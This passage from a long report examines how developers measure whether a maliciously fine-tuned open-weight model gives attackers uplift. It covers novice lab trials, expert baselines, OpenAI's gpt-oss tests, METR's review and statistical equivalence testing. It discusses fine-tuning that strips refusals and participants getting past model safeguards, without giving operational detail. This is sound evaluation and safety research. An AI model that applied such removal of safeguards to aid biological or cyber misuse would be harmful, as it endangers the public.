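Participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3 and similar models from Google and Anthropic, so the models don't explain the difference. But the tasks were very different. A participant can copy a model's answer to a written question, and in the computer-based study the models often did better without the novice. On LAB-Bench, for example, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices with models scored 42.2%. In a laboratory, copying an answer isn't enough, because the participant has to carry out the advice and keep cells alive.

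Search also compared better with language models in the laboratory than on the Virology Capabilities Test. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Videos that answer the test's questions on tacit knowledge are harder to find. Novices scored 5.1% on the test with search alone and 27.7% with both search and models.

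In one set of tasks in the computer-based study, on a virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave the participants the scientific paper that contained the method. The group with models scored 53.4% and the group without them 58.2%. The researchers suspect that supplying the paper removed the models' advantage in finding it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this isn't a clean test of that explanation. But the explanation fits the laboratory result, where ordinary search already gave people much of what they needed.

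In the computer-based study, extra time also had a different effect than it did at Los Alamos. People with models kept improving on most tests while those without them mostly did not, so a shorter study would have found less uplift.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

Many people took the laboratory result as evidence that the need for practical skill protects the public, since a chatbot can't give a novice that skill. In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, challenged this reading based on the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. It looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 before doing any practical work.

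Among people with models, the success rate in the practical part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 who requested materials had asked for the right pieces and only 12 completed the task, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested both right and wrong pieces. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong pieces and four more were using the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded.

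The 41% is probably too high for the group as a whole, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, about half of those who got as far as requesting materials failed at a step that a better model could have done for them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly written questions better. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

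Neither article reports a new trial with better models, so nobody knows how much uplift a repeat would find. The 2025 result is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of that summer, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026, whether open or closed.

### What carries over to a fine-tuned open model

No published trial appears to have compared people using a maliciously fine-tuned open model with people using only internet search. Gopal and colleagues came closest. Their model, Spicy, had lost its refusals and had extra training in virology, but the study had no search-only group. OpenAI did not test its fine-tuned gpt-oss with novices.

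The existing evidence still partly applies, because the refusals that malicious fine-tuning removes don't seem to have been the main obstacle in the two larger studies. Active Site's participants worked without safety classifiers, and in the computer-based study 89.6% of people with models reported no difficulty getting past safeguards. But all of them were working on research tasks. Someone who asked openly for help with a weapon would probably meet more refusals from a closed model, and would gain more from an open model that doesn't refuse.

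The studies are also evidence about a fine-tuned model if it resembles the models that participants used. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 or lower on most biology tests, and o3 was among the models in Active Site's trial. If novices didn't get a very large benefit from o3 and its rivals together, they probably wouldn't have got one from gpt-oss. This argument assumes that similar test scores mean similar usefulness to a novice, which the studies give reason to doubt. It also doesn't apply to newer open models that are more capable than any model in the trial.

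A developer could answer the question directly by running a trial with its own fine-tuned model, but the timing is difficult. One of the people who ran the Active Site trial writes in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The post proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. If a trial reveals a problem, the developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model already in use. The proposal excludes releases that nobody can roll back, and an open-weight release is one of these.

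Money is less of an obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the seven-figure budget that OpenAI imagined for an attacker who fine-tunes gpt-oss. Most of the cost is fixed, and METR describes adding another model as straightforward once the participants are in place. A developer with a nearly finished open model could ask to include the fine-tuned version in someone else's ongoing trial, if the organisers can keep the weights secure.

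### What counts as "other baseline resources"

Companies mostly use studies like these to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) sets out a threshold that the policies of its members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, largely share. A model crosses it if, compared with "other baseline resources", it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The brief does not define how much help is significant or which resources count, and the members' policies of May 2025 differed on the resources.

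| Company | What its policy compared the model with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | Online resources at the level of 2023 |
| Amazon | Other publicly available research or tools |

Suppose that a new open model, with its refusals removed, lets novices answer 20% of the questions in the computer-based study. In that study, the score with search alone, which is roughly OpenAI's baseline, was about 5%, so the uplift is 15 points. If publicly available tools include the models of mid-2025, the comparison score rises to about 17% and the uplift falls to 3 points. A company could reasonably call the first result significant and the second negligible, even though the model and the novices are the same in both.

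Anthropic's date leaves it unclear whether "online resources" includes chatbots, because people could already use GPT-4 online in 2023. The ambiguity may not matter much in this case, as OpenAI found at most a mild uplift from GPT-4, but it would matter a great deal for a baseline set in 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum gives a reason to base the comparison on a fixed year. If the baseline includes everything currently available, each new model may look harmless because other models have improved too, even as they all become dangerously capable. The Forum also warns that a fixed year may become too inflexible, and it calls the right baseline an open question.

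### Does a search-only group still exist?

A researcher who wants to compare a model with search alone now has trouble finding people who use search alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that people in the control group may use chatbots after hours. If a share c of the control group does this and benefits as much as the treatment group:

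measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

If 40% of the control group secretly uses a chatbot, a true uplift of 15 points is measured as 9. This error makes a model look safer than it is, so a developer who wants to publish has little incentive to look for it.

One solution is to block AI. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results, on participants' laptops and on the network, and told participants not to study at home. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Others may have used it without admitting it, but hidden use would have to be far more common to distort the result much. Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They asked the control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary, but could not see whether anyone used a chatbot elsewhere.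 They argue that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat because they earned an hourly wage whatever their score. Paying for success would make participants try harder, as a real attacker would, but it would also give them a reason to cheat.

Even if a study blocks every AI tool, participants can still find web pages that AI has already written. Blocking also makes the control group unlike most attackers, who can use a chatbot whenever they want. The result shows how much the new model helps compared with having no AI, but not how much its release would add to the models already available.

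The second option is a pre-AI standard, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline. Nobody can recreate the web of that year, so a new trial has to approximate it by blocking AI. Researchers could instead reuse the results of an earlier control group. According to METR's post, one of the main benefits of the Active Site trial was that it established what novices can do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Future trials could compare their participants' success rates with that trial's control group, in which 6.6% completed the three core tasks and 55.3% grew cells. This would save the cost of a new control group but lose the benefit of random assignment. If the new participants happened to be better in the laboratory than Active Site's, their skill would look like uplift from the model.

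The third option is to let the control group use existing models, as attackers can. The study then becomes a comparison with released models, using human participants. This option is the most relevant of the three for a decision about open weights, but only if the control group gets the best existing open model with its refusals removed.

The drawback is that such a trial needs many people. Suppose each participant attempts one task and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To distinguish a success rate of 17% from one of 5%, they need about 100 people per group. To distinguish 20% from 17%, they need about 2,600 per group. Giving each person many tasks would reduce these numbers, but researchers can't do much of that in a laboratory trial when a single task takes weeks.

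Researchers could avoid choosing one meaning of "baseline resources" by using two control groups, one without AI and one with the best existing open model. However, with about 75 people per group, as in the Active Site trial, the comparison with the existing model could detect a large jump in what novices can do but would almost certainly miss a difference of a few points.

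## Comparing with human experts

Detecting a difference between two similar models in a trial may require thousands of novices. Developers often use a cheaper method, giving their test questions to about a dozen specialists and comparing the model's score with theirs.

An expert baseline makes a score easier to interpret. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI put expert performance at about 20% on one biology test and 80% on another, so a model that scored 50% on both would be far ahead of the experts on the first and far behind them on the second. This comparison measures the model's ability, but not how much a release would add to what attackers can do.

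### When an expert's score bears on uplift

The experts' score matters for uplift only if the attacker has a specialist, could recruit one, or could use the model in place of one. The fact that experts get half the questions right does not help someone who has no expert.

Suppose a specialist can solve 50 of 100 laboratory problems, a novice with a search engine can solve 10, and a new open model can also solve 50.

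| Attacker | Problems solved without the model | Problems solved with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who can't recruit a specialist | 10 | Up to 50 | Up to 40 |
| Group that could hire a specialist | 50 | 50 | None in problems solved, but a saving in money and secrecy |
| Group that already has a specialist | 50 | 50, or more if the two solve different problems | Probably small |

All three rows have the same model and the same expert score, so a developer who reports only that the model matches experts hasn't said which row applies. Two attributes in Zhang's taxonomy, prior domain knowledge and organizational capacity, help determine this. The second row probably describes fewer attackers than it seems to, because a specialist may go to the police if someone approaches them about a biological weapon.

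The "up to" in the first row matters too, because a novice may not be able to use the model's knowledge. On written questions, novices can use much of it. In the computer-based study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with models scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where virologists average about 22%, so the models of mid-2025 roughly made up for the lack of a virologist on those questions. In Active Site's laboratory trial, however, novices with o3 and competing models completed the three core tasks no more often than novices without them, although o3 had already scored above OpenAI's expert baseline on most of the company's written biology tests. A high score therefore shows that a model might replace a specialist, but a trial with novices is needed to show that it does.

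### The expert baselines for gpt-oss

OpenAI used expert baselines for all four of its own biology tests of gpt-oss, but it didn't define them in the same way.

| Test | How OpenAI defined the baseline | Baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 80th percentile of experts | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 experts on 52 questions | 36.4% | Below |
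| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | The experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | Within about five points |
| Gryphon Free Response | An approximate expert score | About 20% | Above |

About four-fifths of the experts score at or below the 80th percentile. The 36.4% comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also says that the ProtocolQA figure is based on 19 experts. The experts for TroubleshootingBench and the tacit knowledge test had a doctorate in a relevant field, such as virology or genetics, and at least a year of laboratory work. OpenAI gives much less detail about the Gryphon baseline.

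OpenAI judged that the fine-tuned model was very capable at answering written questions about biology but still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. The comparison with open models alone would not have shown this shortfall, because gpt-oss was clearly ahead of them on TroubleshootingBench.

The experts also need to have answered the same questions as the model. On the virology test, the expert average of 22% comes from a question set that includes laboratory photographs. Because gpt-oss can't process images, OpenAI tested it on 101 questions that don't need them. Experts might find those questions easier or harder than the full set, so 22% is only a rough estimate of how they would score on those 101.

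### An average expert, a strong expert or a panel

Whether a model passes can depend on which summary of the experts' scores the tester uses. On the full virology test, the 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI estimates their 80th percentile at 31%. A model that scored 27% would beat the average but not the 80th percentile. The novices who used models scored 27.7%, which is also between the two.

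The 80th percentile is also unstable when there are few experts. With 12 experts, it is close to the third-best score, so replacing one or two of them could move it by several points.

Using the experts' most common answer usually sets a higher bar than any typical individual would. Suppose three experts answer ten multiple-choice questions and each gets 6 right. Between them they make 12 mistakes. If eight questions catch out one expert each and the other two questions catch out two experts each, with the same wrong answer, then the most common answer is right on eight questions. The consensus scores 80% although nobody in the group scored above 60%. A model with 70% would beat all three experts and still fail. (If experts share a misconception, the consensus shares it too, so the gain isn't guaranteed.)

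The average expert score represents whichever specialist an attacking group happens to find, the 80th percentile a strong specialist, and the consensus something like a panel. A novice who can't recruit anyone would benefit from a model as good as an average specialist, so the average is the more cautious choice for a developer worried about novices. The higher bars make it easier to report that a model is "below expert level", so the developer should choose a bar before seeing the scores. Publishing the whole spread of expert scores takes no extra work and lets readers apply their own bar.

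### Hacking tests and the experience a task requires

OpenAI had no measured human baseline for hacking. It wrote only that it expected a cybersecurity professional to be able to solve all five of its simulated networks and most of the capture-the-flag challenges. That estimate was enough to show that gpt-oss performed below a professional on the networks, because it scored zero without hints and any competent professional would have done better.

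The human baseline for the professional-level challenges was less clear-cut. One caption in the study refers to a professional human level of 50%, while the text estimates how many attempts gpt-oss would need to reach 75%. "Most" could mean either, so whether a model that scored 60% passed would depend on which figure was used. OpenAI was careful to treat a poor result as a strong sign that a model lacked skills needed for autonomous attacks, but not to treat a good result as proof that a model had reached the High threshold.

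AISI grades tasks by the experience or time a person would need to complete them. For example, it sorts its hacking tasks into four levels of experience. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and later reached 50%. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete a task at the top level.

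The second scale is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For hacking tasks, that length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months.

Grading tasks by the experience they require is better for assessing uplift than a single expert score, because it indicates what level of human help an attacker could do without. If a fine-tuned open model reliably completes practitioner-level tasks but fails at expert-level ones, apprentice-level attackers could use it in place of a practitioner but would still need an expert for the hardest steps.

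The grades are less reliable than measured scores because AISI bases its task lengths on experts' estimates of how long the work would take. A long task also isn't necessarily a difficult one, since it may take a person ten hours because it is tedious, and a model doesn't get bored.

Trends in hours also go out of date quickly. AISI called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, and at that rate one hour in mid-2025 would have become just under three hours by mid-2026. But in July 2026 the two best closed models completed The Last Ones, a network that takes an expert about 20 hours, in more than half of their attempts. This is only one network, but the result is far above what that rate would predict.

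### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, METR reviewed the company's plans for malicious fine-tuning and testing. In its October 2025 account of the review, METR reports making 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. In its model card, OpenAI reports adopting nine of the 17. METR counts eight as implemented and one as partly addressed, which probably explains the difference.

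Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which METR describes as close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and ProtocolQA was the exception. If a model had to beat experts on all four to count as High, then ProtocolQA was all that kept o3 below the line, and a fault in that one test could change a model's rating. There had in fact been a fault, because an early version of ProtocolQA overestimated models' performance. OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. It also added the training on deliberately faulty protocols that METR had asked for. (o3 fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench too, but that test was new.)

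METR didn't know whether a model had to beat experts on all four tests, because OpenAI had not published its criteria. One of METR's urgent recommendations was that OpenAI state and justify them, including which expert baselines a model would need to exceed. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that also includes threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, how it had set them or how the pre-registration worked.

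METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions but did remove a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. The comparison concerned OpenAI's response on these criteria.

There is a reasonable case for using judgement instead of a fixed rule, because a rule applied mechanically to the faulty version of ProtocolQA might have given a model the wrong rating. Judgement also lets developers err on the side of caution, as OpenAI did in July 2025 when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High without "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

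But a threshold is registered in advance so that the developer can't move it after seeing the results, and nobody outside can check a private threshold. METR would prefer published thresholds that stay the same from one model to the next. As a compromise, it suggests that developers share any changes with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. For an open-weight release, a reviewer under a nondisclosure agreement could at least confirm that the developer set the threshold before getting the fine-tuned model's scores.

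### Where models stand against the experts

OpenAI has since published more detail in the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, which gives an "indicative threshold" for each of the four biology tests that now bear on the High rating and identifies the group of experts it came from. The table compares these thresholds with the scores of two closed models. The first, described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), is a specialist biology model available only to organisations OpenAI approves.

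| Test | Expert threshold | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (June 2026) | GPT-6 Astra, as scored | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 51.2% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 53.3% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 81.1% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

Whether GPT-6 Astra passes on tacit knowledge depends on how the tester counts refusals. It answered 63.3% of the questions correctly, and it refused another 26.7% or answered them only in part for safety reasons. OpenAI counts those as correct to get an upper limit of 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which would give 63.3 ÷ 73.3, or about 86%. Refusals affect GPT-Rosalind-5.5 less because OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. A maliciously fine-tuned open model should refuse almost no questions,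 so testers can compare its raw score directly with the experts'.

By OpenAI's count, GPT-6 Astra scores above the experts on three of four tests, and the company treats it as High as a precaution. In 2025, o3 also scored above the experts on three of four, but OpenAI rated it below High. The two decisions may well be consistent, because OpenAI has changed its set of tests. TroubleshootingBench has apparently replaced the Gryphon test, and o3 would probably have passed only two tests in the current set. But readers have to work this out for themselves, because OpenAI still doesn't say how many thresholds a model must exceed or whether some count for more. OpenAI has therefore answered METR's complaint only partly, at best.

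ProtocolQA is the only one of the four tests on which experts still lead, even though it uses well-known published procedures and models now do better than experts on unpublished ones. GPT-Rosalind-5.5's extra biology training raised its TroubleshootingBench score by 9 points over the general model GPT-5.5, but left it a point lower on ProtocolQA. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing per answer, also did no better on ProtocolQA. The models may be weak at spotting errors, or there may be a problem with the questions or the marking, for instance if the marking scheme rejects sensible answers that the question writers didn't think of. Until someone has read the failed answers to find out, developers shouldn't use this test to argue that a model is below expert level.

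AISI's own tests used a different set of experts and, like the other three, found that models outperformed them. Biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions, and chemists scored 48% on the chemistry set. By late 2025, AISI had found models that did up to 60% better than the experts on such questions. This is relative to the experts' score, so in biology it would mean answering about 61% of questions correctly, 23 points more than the experts. Models were also up to 90% better than experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

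AI has progressed most in hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra has solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which AISI had expected to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

### After models pass the experts

Once a model scores well above human experts, their score is little help in judging further progress. An expert average of 22% can't show whether a rise from 55% to 61% makes a model more dangerous. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench and the tacit knowledge test may be saturated (scores are too close to the ceiling to separate strong models) and is considering retiring both. Both biology tests still appeared in October, in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). OpenAI has already retired the hacking tests it used for the High threshold.

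The older human-expert baselines remain useful for open-weight models that trail the closed frontier. A fine-tuned open model that scores below average experts on several sound tests probably lacks something an attacker would need, and that finding doesn't weaken when a competitor releases a better model. If the model scores above the experts, these tests no longer rule out serious help to novices, and a harder test or a trial with people should come next.

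For some harder tests, the passing score is based on experts' opinions instead of their measured scores. For its Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI now uses tasks such as predicting how well altered versions of AAV, a virus that carries genes in gene therapy, will assemble. Measuring a biologist's unaided score would make little sense, because the task involves learning patterns from 5,000 labelled sequences. OpenAI instead consulted experts inside and outside the company and set a provisional bar of 0.60, on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.53, compared with 0.29 for a simple baseline using ESM-2, an open-weight protein model. For the three newer tasks of this kind, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting the bars was difficult.

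Thresholds based on opinion can change. In June 2026, OpenAI set the level of concern at 50% on a test of identifying proteins that bind to a target, and at an 80% win rate over existing software on a test of designing DNA. Three months later, it gave its past thresholds for the same two tests as 30% and 90%. The change affected no rating, because every model it reported was far below all four figures, but it is the kind of change METR wanted developers to announce beforehand.

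SecureBio's ReproBAIT test uses published research as its baseline. An agent has to rebuild a biological AI tool from the papers that describe it, and the testers compare the result with the performance that the original researchers reported. SecureBio found that the helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task. This is still a comparison with experts, but it uses finished work that they produced with their usual tools and as much time as they needed.

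*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own research, including the two models that lead its general capability index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This suggests testing a fine-tuned open model on a whole project that a specialist would otherwise run, using harmless materials, and having other specialists judge the work as they would a colleague's. The result doesn't show that an attacker would still need a specialist, because Epoch AI's work is neither virology nor hacking.

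## Turning score differences into a claim about uplift

After subtracting a comparator's score from the new model's, the developer has to decide what claim the difference supports. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a new open model as an attacker would, and it scores 46% on a biology test.

| Comparator (all figures invented) | Score | New model minus comparator | Headline the difference would support |
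|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing open model, as released | 43% | +3 | The release adds a little to what people can download |
| The same open model, fine-tuned alike | 47% | −1 | The release adds nothing |
| Closed model, helpful-only | 52% | −6 | The new model trails the frontier |
| Experts | 54% | −8 | The new model is below expert level |
| Novices with internet search | 18% | +28 | The new model far exceeds what a novice can find |

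The −1 difference is the most relevant to a decision to publish, because it compares two models that an attacker could download, both with the same fine-tuning. The +3 leaves out the 4 points that the existing model gains from fine-tuning. The −6 matters only if attackers can use the closed model with its safeguards off, and the −8 only if they could get an expert's help.

The +28 compares a model working alone with people, so it doesn't measure the uplift for novices. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in their computer-based study that novices often score lower with a model's help than the model does alone. If novices using the new model reached 35% on the invented test, their uplift over search would be 17 points.

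Subtracting one score from another also assumes that testers asked and marked the questions in the same way each time. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for picking out a model's final answer from its text, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. The answer format can also hide a difference between models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that asked for one correct answer. When SecureBio required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

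### How uncertain the differences are

A test contains only some of the questions that its writers could have asked, and a different selection would have produced different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to calculate this uncertainty. Suppose the invented test has 52 questions, like OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, and each model answers each question once. (No real model could score exactly 43% on 52 questions, but that doesn't affect the argument.) For scores near 45%:

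standard error of one score = √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 52) = 6.9 points

standard error of a difference = √(6.9² + 6.9²) = 9.8 points

95% interval = difference ± 1.96 × 9.8 = difference ± 19 points

Four of the five headline differences have almost no statistical support, because the intervals for the +3 (−16 to +22), the −1 (−20 to +18), the −6 and the −8 all include zero. Only the 28-point lead over novices is clearly more than chance, with an interval from about 11 to 45. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it ignores chance variation in which novices took part.

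More questions would help, provided they are independent. OpenAI had three questions for each of TroubleshootingBench's 52 protocols but tested models on only one of the three. Using all 156 would reduce the ±19 to ±11 if the questions were independent. But a model that understands a protocol is likely to do well on all three of its questions, so the right figure is somewhere between the two. Miller found that on one popular reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

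Testers can also have each model answer every question several times. This reduces the noise in the scores that comes from randomness in the answers, but not from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

An interval can therefore describe either "benchmark accuracy", which is how well a model does on these particular questions, or "generalized accuracy", which is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its statistical guidance, uses these terms. A claim about uplift needs generalized accuracy, because attackers won't face the test's questions. Its interval is usually wider. For its hacking tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI calculated the intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each challenge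 while keeping the challenges fixed. Those intervals describe performance on the challenges OpenAI used, so they understate the uncertainty about hacking ability in general.

Published intervals are often too narrow for other reasons as well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If they were 50% too small, an interval that should be ±19 would be published as about ±10.

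### Why "no significant difference" does not show equivalence

The developer in the example might report that the new model "did not differ significantly" from the existing open model. That would be true, but a test with 52 questions would give the same result about two times in three even if the new model were 15 points better. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that such a result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. Reporting results this way also gives developers an incentive to ask fewer questions, since a smaller test makes it easier to report that they found no uplift.

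In an equivalence test, the tester assumes there is a material difference and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. Before testing, the tester sets an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference they will still treat as no material uplift. In the usual version, described in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), the tester runs two one-sided tests, one against a difference above the margin and one against a difference below its negative. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between these two limits.

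A developer deciding whether to publish needs only one of these tests, because it doesn't matter for safety if the new model is much worse than the existing one. The upper end of the 90% interval has to be below the margin. For the difference of −1, the upper end is −1 + 1.645 × 9.8, or about 15 points, so the developer can't rule out a lead of 5 points, or even 14.

The table shows how to read other results with a margin of 5 points.

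| 90% interval for the new model's lead | Conclusion on this test |
|---|---|
| −3 to +3 | No lead detected, and a material one ruled out |
| +1 to +4 | A real lead, but too small to count as material |
| +2 to +12 | A real lead that may or may not be material |
| +7 to +13 | A material lead |
| −17 to +15 (the invented −1) | Undetermined |

Developers can also report the tightest margin their data support, as the researchers did in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation. In the example, that would be 15 points. Readers can then apply their own standard, though a developer could still decide after seeing the result that a 15-point difference is immaterial.

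That temptation is the reason to set the margin first. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, discloses that the researchers adopted a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after seeing their main results. They rightly call the analysis exploratory. Many developers don't state a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model (a copy that needs less memory) was as good as the original, and none gave a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible".

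Choosing the margin is harder than testing against it. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what result would change a decision, which here is the smallest lead that would make the developer withhold the weights. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis use the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. That would be a bad rule here, because with 52 questions the margin would be about 24 points, and a developer could make it larger by asking fewer questions. Even a reasonable margin can fail if a developer uses it for many releases in a row, because small increases add up.

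### How many questions a 5-point margin needs

Suppose the developer accepts a 5% risk of wrongly ruling out a 5-point lead. It also wants an 80% chance of passing the test if the two models are really equal. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842. When each model answers its own set of questions, the number needed per model is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,200

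If the two models perform equally well, the developer would need about 1,200 questions for a 5-point margin, more than 20 times the size of TroubleshootingBench. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would raise the number to about 4,900, and doubling it to 10 would lower it to about 300. If the new model is really 2 points ahead, it is only 3 points below the 5-point margin, and the developer would need about 3,400 questions.

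By Lakens's formula, it would take about 1,700 questions to show that the new model is less than 5 points better or worse. For two-sided claims like this, Singh uses the formula that gives smaller counts, so the counts in that paper give a chance of success closer to 60% than the stated 80%. Those counts are about right for the one-sided claim that a release decision needs.

Few developers can get experts to write 1,200 new biology questions, but they can reduce the number by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. Both models will get many of the easy questions right and many of the hard ones wrong, and those questions contribute nothing to the difference. What matters is d, the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right:

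n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d ÷ 0.05²

| Share of questions that only one model gets right | Questions needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|
| 50% (about what chance would produce if the models' answers were unrelated) | About 1,200 |
| 30% | About 740 |
| 20% | About 490 |
| 12% | About 300 |

The 12% is the median in Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Two models from different companies will probably disagree more often, so developers should measure d in a pilot instead of using Singh's figure.

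*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a 5-point equivalence margin beforehand and compared models on the same 635 items. GPT-5.3-chat, with some added software, was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin. It was equivalent to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 only within 7 points, so the paper reported near-parity rather than a match.

In the invented example, the developer gave both models the same 52 questions. If exactly one model was right on 20% of them, comparing the models question by question lowers the upper end of the interval for the −1-point difference from 15 points to about 9. That is still above the margin, but the improvement requires no extra testing.

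The question-by-question results also show how much an attacker might gain from having both models. With a difference of −1 point and disagreement on 20% of the questions, the new model alone is right on 9.5% of them and the existing one alone on 10.5%. Someone who could tell which answer was right would score 56.5% with both models, compared with 47% with just the existing one. A gain is possible even when the total scores tie. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, each of one model pair on one task, the compressed model scored the same as its original, but in 128 of those the two got different questions right.

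Some of the 9.5 points will be luck, because a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. To estimate how much, testers can run the existing model twice and count how often the second run succeeds where the first failed. If that is also 9.5%, the new model has added no more than a second attempt with the existing model would. Developers can publish the pass or fail result for each numbered question without revealing the question itself, which would let outsiders check these figures.

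### When the best comparator is partly lucky

Testers identify the best existing open model by its score, but the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes it in AI leaderboards, where scores near the top tend to be too high.

Suppose that three existing open models would each score 41% on an unlimited supply of similar questions and the new model would score 46%, a true lead of 5 points. On 52 questions, each score has a standard error of about 7 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the three existing models' scores will be too high by about 0.85 standard errors on average, or roughly 6 points. The best comparator would therefore score about 47% on average, and the testers would report an average difference of −1. The invented table has the same difference, which seemed to show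 that the release added nothing.

The bias from comparing a new model with the best-scoring baseline is smaller when all the models answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises every score, but it still always favours a finding of no uplift. OpenAI had three main open comparators for gpt-oss, and a near tie with the best of three is more likely to happen by luck than a near tie with a single model. On a small test, a near tie with the best comparator is therefore weaker evidence of no uplift than it seems.

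This bias comes from noise, not practice on the test, so keeping the questions private doesn't reduce it. One remedy is to choose the best comparator on half of the questions and measure the new model's lead on the other half. Another is to test the winner again on new questions. Using more questions also reduces the bias, which would be only about 1.2 points with 1,200 questions. The method in *SOTA or Luck?* estimates the bias and subtracts it, which in one example lowers a score by 0.9 points, to 78.3%.

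Running many tests makes false positives more likely. If a developer runs eight independent tests and no real differences exist, the chance that at least one test will show a significant difference is still about one in three. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence for each difference. That makes sense for a company that wants to advertise its model as better than a rival's. In a safety evaluation, however, the correction makes real leads easier to miss, so a developer shouldn't apply it and then report finding no significant leads.

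### From points to risk

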